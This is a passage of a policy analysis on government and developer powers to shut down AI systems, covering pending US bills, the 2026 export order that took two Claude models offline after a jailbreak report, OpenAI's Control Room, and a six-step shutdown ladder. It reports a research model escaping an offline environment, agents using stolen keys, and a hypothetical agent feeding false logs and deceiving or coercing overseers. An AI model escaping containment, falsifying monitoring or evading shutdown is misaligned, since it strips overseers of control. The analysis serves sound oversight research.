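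However, the threshold for harm is high, and the Hugging Face break-in caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Officials would have had to argue that agents capable of that break-in could foreseeably do something far worse. They would at least have had a report to start from, because the bill makes loss of control a reportable incident even when it happens during a test. The bill exempts tests only for deception that the evaluation was designed to provoke.

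*Congress moves at tech pace* supports such reporting but warns that it could be falsely reassuring. The number of reported escapes may fall because a developer has trained its model not to try, or because the model now tries only when nobody is watching, and the reports would look the same in both cases.

A less obvious flaw is that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. As algorithms improve, equally capable models will need less computing and fall outside the law, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

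In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules to the FRONTIER Act on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). An updated version would add penalties for near misses and guarantee verifiers embedded access to companies, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for corporate risk managers.

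On 19 November, Lieu's colleagues Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would combine safety frameworks and incident reports with "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose, in Jacobs's words, "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors promise due process and would let states adopt stronger rules. They were still taking advice on the legal text.

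Bureau of AI criticizes both "serious and immediate danger" and California's "emergency" as "standards of judgment, not measurements". That is true, but fixed triggers alone would not cover incidents that nobody foresaw.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

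A court test would provide a useful check, because officials would have to show their evidence to an independent judge before they stopped anything. Judges can grant temporary orders within a day or so when they have to. The requirement that disaster be "imminent" is a bigger problem, because proof of that might come only after the model had copied itself elsewhere. A lower standard of proof for short pauses would ease this problem.

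The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would apply without proof that a particular project was about to cause a disaster, but deciding which traits count is difficult. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

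None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Europe, China and Britain

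Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on these models began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

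The Commission can act without waiting for an incident where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can first evaluate the model, including through access to its source code. It may also open a dialogue with the provider and make any resulting commitments legally binding. EU courts can review its decisions.

But this power applies to products, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission would therefore have trouble using it against a model that a company ran only in its own laboratory. A withdrawal would also apply only in the EU, so the same model could keep running in California.

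China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. They mainly address unlawful content rather than loss of control.

Britain has no dedicated AI law. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. The UK AI Security Institute tests models in cooperation with their developers and has no power to order a shutdown.

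The table compares the main powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Power | Status | Who decides | Trigger | Who is covered | Speed and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | **Law** | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Optional dialogue first, EU courts afterwards |
| China's interim measures | **Law** | Regulators | Uncorrected or serious violation | Public generative AI services | Suspension usually follows a failure to correct |
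| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | Incident that has occurred | Companies with $500 million in revenue from AI they offer to others | Petition does not suspend the order; D.C. Circuit review |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Federal government | Catastrophic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Emergency power alongside regular audits |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of a bill | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Frontier developers | Sponsors promise due process |
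| California's recommendations | Recommendation | State officials | Emergency in which a company refuses to act | AI developers | Immediate order |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | Court decides before the model is blocked |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Congress, through the ban itself | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Developers of such systems | Standing ban |
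| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer, or a court by injunction | No order by officials | Developers of the largest models | Switch required before training |

Both enacted powers apply only once a company offers its AI to others. Legislators know how to regulate products, which have a provider, a market and customers to protect. But the model that did most of the hacking in July was never going to be a product. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can seem small but have often obstructed legislation. For shutdown powers, definitions and scope also determine whether the law covers the most dangerous stage of a project.

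### Pressure short of an order

A government without the legal power to order a shutdown can still ask a company to pause its work. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in encryption methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

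On 5 December the companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A request is quick and needs no statute, and a company may take it seriously because the government making it also buys the company's models and controls its exports. A request also suits this case because a public order would have alerted attackers that there was something to find. But the companies can comply only in part or not at all, and outsiders cannot easily check what they did. If the companies had stopped, nobody could have appealed on behalf of the researchers who lost their work.

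The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing such weaknesses carefully but against slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause at two American companies would give defenders more time only if no one else was close to finding the same flaws.

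## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to withdraw its newest AI model. The company refused, and the Commerce Department then barred every foreign national from using the model. Less than five hours later, Anthropic had switched it off for all its customers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model.

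### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same model, which by Anthropic's account finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

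The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) while testing Fable 5, and Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Herrera and Nolan base this account on unnamed sources, and Amazon has declined to discuss the conversations. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

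Anthropic had less than a day's warning by every account, but the two sides disagree about how much. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official claims the company said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The Decoder says the 90 minutes began with the formal order, but Axios, like Herrera and Nolan, places the deadline before the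 order.

Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models. Only withdrawal was realistic in 90 minutes, since Anthropic's eventual fix took more than two weeks to build, test and clear with the government. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

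### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick used an export control, a legal restriction on foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. He sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, News Times (2026) reports, citing a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

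US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco without permanent residence as well as a customer in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that evening, so it cut off everybody. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown.

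The order stopped access to two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to stop training, delete the weights or hand them over, and the company's other models stayed online. Customers used the two models only over the internet and held no copies, so switching off the service was enough to cut them off. The order may also have kept some employees away from the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could exclude the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

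It is doubtful that the department had this power. Users of an online model send questions and receive answers, but never see the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

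The government could reply that access can leak the technology, because a foreign developer can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover that version. The order's scope was also hard to justify. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but he applied the restriction to all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

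Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal authority was "plausible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the order a week later, so a court may never rule on whether it was legal.

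### What the jailbreak showed

In the letter, Lutnick described an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no evidence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, made the case publicly, writing that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

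Anthropic replied the same evening that the finding was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration the company had seen turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

On 30 June, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older Claude Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what a defender would normally ask.

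Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the reported abilities as well short of cutting-edge. The government had a better argument. If Amazon could find a narrow bypass within two days of the launch, somebody else might soon find a broad one, and the abilities behind Fable 5's filters were far greater than those of the models in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually, and CyberScoop reports that the Amazon findings convinced officials it would happen soon.

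But no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so this argument applies to any sufficiently capable model that relies on filters. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". An administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same kind of threat. That position is consistent, but it means the real worry was the model's underlying ability. The government had known about the Mythos models' abilities since April, when Anthropic released the first one to a small group of companies. It had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

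### How the models came back

By 14 June Anthropic had sent senior engineers to Washington, but two days later the talks had stalled. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because officials could approve its users one by one. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

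The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming work than the old safeguards did. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts rated highly the safeguards that were in place when it acted.

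Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

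In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. They would review an export licence application, but he said the law did not require them to review the order (S&P Global, 2026).

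This left most of the important questions open. On 18 June, four members of the House had written to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, and whether the department had tested other companies' models in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. The government has not made its evaluation public or said whether CAISI assessed the jailbreak before Lutnick sent his letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment led to the order or came after it.

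### The quarrel with the administration

Anthropic had been at odds with the administration for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would favour it. A more serious dispute followed over Anthropic's contracts, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The designation, which no American company had received before, also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in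 Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which have so far disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government, finding that it had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and rejected the claim that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech rights. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a company which openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling was still in force when the appeals court decided, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*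 (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

Lin's finding about motive concerns the Pentagon dispute. Another department issued the June order, and the evidence that it was also a punishment is weaker. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. The Decoder cites an unnamed source's view that the White House wanted to send a message. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" and a loss of trust had led to the controls, and that the company could have avoided them by engaging more. By their account, the decision depended partly on how Anthropic had behaved, not only on what the model could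 do.

Other facts suggest that the security concern was genuine. Amazon, which helped raise the concern, stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The National Security Agency had pressed for emergency controls even before the launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, though without a binding order.

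The most likely explanation is that officials were worried about the model and reacted more harshly because they distrusted the company. This is an inference, and nobody has published a document that would settle it.

### A fast shutdown without a procedure

The shutdown came about a day after Jassy's warning, but few dangerous projects would be so easy to stop. Another company had found the problem and brought it to the government, both models were online services under one developer's control, and that developer obeyed an order it thought was wrong. None of these conditions would hold for a secret training run or for weights people had already downloaded. Even this cooperative developer turned down the informal request and acted only when it faced legal penalties.

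The shutdown mostly hurt customers. Developers' automated work stopped partway through tasks, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, as Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* describes. Some organisations had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before criminals did, and they lost access for two weeks or more. Foreign organisations waited longest, because the partial return on 26 June was for American ones, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June.

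Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the order more likely singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Either way, a company in Paris that lost its model overnight would have reason to worry, because it had no say in the negotiations that restored access.

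The government acted quickly partly because it skipped steps that would have made a mistake less likely. It published no standard beforehand, gave Anthropic no written evidence and set no date for the order to expire. The models returned through private talks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that it was unclear during those talks what Anthropic had to do. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticised this as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic had said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Several of the bills now before Congress would create such a process.

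Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that only ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release and had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow that scheme. OpenAI had already responded to this pressure on 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, while objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

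## Carrying out a shutdown

A shutdown order takes effect only when somebody stops the machines. In June 2026 Anthropic carried out such an order for two models in less than five hours, because it controlled both and chose to obey. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single switch can turn off AI in general. A powerful model runs on many computers at once, so unplugging one of them would not stop it. How hard a shutdown is depends mostly on whether the target is a training run, a model that a company hosts for customers, or a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine.

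### What there is to stop

A training run is the easiest AI workload to shut down. Its chips must exchange results after every round of calculations, so switching off a small part of the cluster stalls the rest until engineers rearrange the work. No customers depend on an unfinished model. The developer regularly saves the weights in case of a breakdown, and can resume from the latest copy if the shutdown order was a mistake. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a three-day pause on a cluster of 100,000 chips wastes about $14 million, roughly a tenth of the chip cost of a 29-day run.

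A hosted model is harder to stop because it runs as many identical copies, sometimes in several regions and on the servers of several cloud companies. Stopping it also cuts off customers immediately. But the developer knows where the copies are and can reach all of them.

Closing a data centre does not affect a copy of a model's weights that someone has already moved elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could move it out of the building in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

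### What a willing developer can do

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for stopping research work, which it announced on 9 November 2026. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. Monitoring software reads the reasoning and actions of models in training. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or, in more serious cases, sends the job's ID number to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

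This takes at most 35 seconds. There is a delay because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks every request until the system is working again.

In 35 seconds, a 10-gigabit connection could carry only about 4% of a one-terabyte model. But the 35 seconds start when someone, or the monitoring software, decides to intervene, and a recent incident showed how long a job can take to stop. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, even though its environment was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it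 three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, which was enough time for a 10-gigabit connection to carry eleven copies of a one-terabyte model.

Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has a separate procedure for taking down its public models. Control Room works by blocking a model's output, so it can stop tests and reinforcement learning, which require the model to generate text or actions. It apparently would not stop pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from existing text, so halting pretraining would require another mechanism.

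OpenAI also paused work twice in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that in August it suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety. One reason was an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites "preliminary evidence" that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules define as critical. OpenAI therefore stopped some work before it was sure of the danger, which supporters of shutdown powers want an overseer to be able to do.

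After the September escape, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. TechSpot reports that this work was to resume once the company had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. The company will not resume training the escaped model and plans to start a new run with more work on alignment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

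These pauses show that a developer can stop some of its most valuable work within hours and resume it later. They are also evidence against the claim that AI companies will always find an excuse to carry on. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue, and that they explained away earlier cases of models planning to steal their own weights. However, OpenAI paused research, not the products its customers pay for, and it decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not join in, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

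### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

If the developer cannot or will not shut down an AI system, others have to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examines how US authorities could stop a system that had escaped its operator's control. It arranges six options in order, ending with the most costly and least precise. The table gives rough estimates of how long each would take if it worked.

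| Step | Who acts | Rough time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | Minutes to weeks | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | Seconds to minutes | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Seconds to hours | Copies are running on other people's machines |
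| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | Minutes, or days with a court order | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Hours to days | Someone misses a connection, or the legal power proves unsuitable |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Minutes to cut, days or more to get authority | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

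Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. An overseer that relied on this system to raise an alarm would often have received none.

Revoking credentials works well for accounts the operator created. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agents used developer keys they found online to reach Census Bureau data. Only the owner of a stolen key or the service that issued it can cancel it, and both may be unaware that an agent has it.

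The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to prepare for model-level shutdown. This kind of shutdown depends on a company still controlling the model, and Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which none does. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented data-centre capacity. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

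The original developer cannot switch this agent off because its licence gave it no control over the adapted version or the hardware. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials because nobody has a complete list of them. The quickest remaining option is to ask the data centre operator to switch off the right servers. Many server rooms have an emergency power-off control for fires, which also cuts the backup supply. But the operator would have to believe the warning, and might worry that the customer would sue if it proved false. A court order would remove most of that worry, but getting one takes time.

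Cutting the network connections would trap the agent inside the building, where it would keep running. A large data centre may have cables from several carriers, and missing even one would leave the agent a way out. An overseer could prepare by requiring every large data centre to keep an up-to-date list of its outside connections. Verification hardware on every cable, of the kind that Cankaya and colleagues propose, would depend on the same list.

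The steps may also fail together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring, and compromise the computers that would carry out the order. Having six options is therefore much less reassuring if most rely on the same staff and logs.

### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

The paper's main finding is that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Colgan and colleagues identify five ways such an order could fail, including the difficulty of finding where the system is running, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. The realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, but Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would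 Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that a rogue agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court order took effect.

In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system in a known building, where a utility's lawyers would have time to object. The utility could still comply with a request even without an order, but it would risk a lawsuit from its customer. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting utilities that follow an official emergency instruction in good faith.

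Cutting a data centre's grid connection, even under a lawful order, might not stop its computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Batteries typically supply power for the seconds or minutes until diesel generators start, and operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or more. Some new AI campuses generate much of their own power from gas. To stop the generators, someone would have to enter the site or persuade the operator to act, and either could more simply switch off the servers. If a site has fuel for two days, its computers could run for two days after the grid connection is cut, or longer if fuel trucks can get through.

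The US government already relies on this backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their generators so that households could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed an electricity distributor to direct "large-load customers" to use backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

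These orders change where a data centre gets its electricity but leave its computers running. They do not allow officials to disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing, or to turn off its generators. Federal orders of this kind are usually based on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department require temporary connections and the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency. Government lawyers might argue that a rogue AI counts as an emergency, but section 202(c) is meant for maintaining the electricity supply.

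The orders could still help an overseer indirectly, because they give utilities a reason to know which large users they can call on and how quickly each can respond. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to cut electricity use during emergencies at the US campuses it develops directly. A site that can reduce its power use on request must be able to stop or slow some of its computing. However, the promise concerns strain on the grid and does not cover data centres that OpenAI rents from others.

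Colgan and colleagues conclude that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is a fair criticism of most of the bills before Congress, which would create an authority to give orders but would not tell a utility or an internet carrier what to do after receiving one.

### Chips that need a licence to run

An overseer could avoid most of the ladder if the chips themselves stopped working without permission. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips with an "operating license". An authorised body would issue each chip a licence, digitally signed with a secret key and valid for a limited time or amount of computing. A protected area of the chip would check the signature. The chip would run until the licence expired, then stop or slow down unless it received a new one. To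 shut down a project, the authorised body would stop renewing its licences.

The length of the licence involves a trade-off. Suppose each licence lasts for a time *L* and the expiry dates are spread evenly. After the authority stops renewing them, the share of chips still running at time *t* is:

1 − *t* ÷ *L*

With 30-day licences, half the chips would still be running after 15 days, whereas one-day licences would stop half within 12 hours and all within a day. But if the licensing system broke down for 12 hours, one-day licences would also stop half of all the chips that depended on it, including those in harmless projects, while 30-day licences would stop fewer than 2%. In either case, a training run would suffer sooner than other work because it stalls whenever some of its chips stop.

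Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but they would need hardening against skilled attackers, who may include the chip's owner, able to take it apart in a laboratory. Chips already sold without the feature would keep running, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to include it in every new one. For the next several years, licensed chips could at best supplement other ways of stopping a project.

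Both Nvidia and the Chinese government objected in 2025 to building remote shutdown features into chips. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, citing claims that the company's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function. In an August blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch built into hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws.

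Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers will avoid chips that the US government can turn off, but the security concern is real. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article about the AI Kill Switch Act, makes a similar claim about switches in companies' AI systems. The damage from a stolen key would depend on the design. If chips obey a remote command to stop, whoever steals the key to that command could disable them all within minutes. If chips need licences to run, a thief could use a stolen key to keep forbidden chips running, but not to stop anyone else's. To do that, a saboteur would have to disable the licensing authority or block its messages, and most chips would still run until their licences expired, giving the authority time to recover.

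The authority could also divide the key among several bodies. For example, if a licence needs signatures from any three of five bodies, an attacker who controls two of them can neither license a forbidden chip nor stop a permitted one. Two officials could not shut down a project on their own either, but legitimate shutdowns would also be harder, because three of the five bodies would have to refuse to sign.

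### Why nobody can recall open weights

An open-weight model has no central service to switch off. Everyone who downloaded the weights has a complete copy and can copy it again or run it without contacting the developer. An overseer could order the developer to take down the original file, but even the developer doesn't know where all the copies are.

Deleting most of the copies would not be enough, because a single surviving copy could replace all the others. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy, and an overseer has an independent 99% chance of finding and deleting each one. The chance of deleting all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if the success rate were 99.9%, the chance would be only about 37%.

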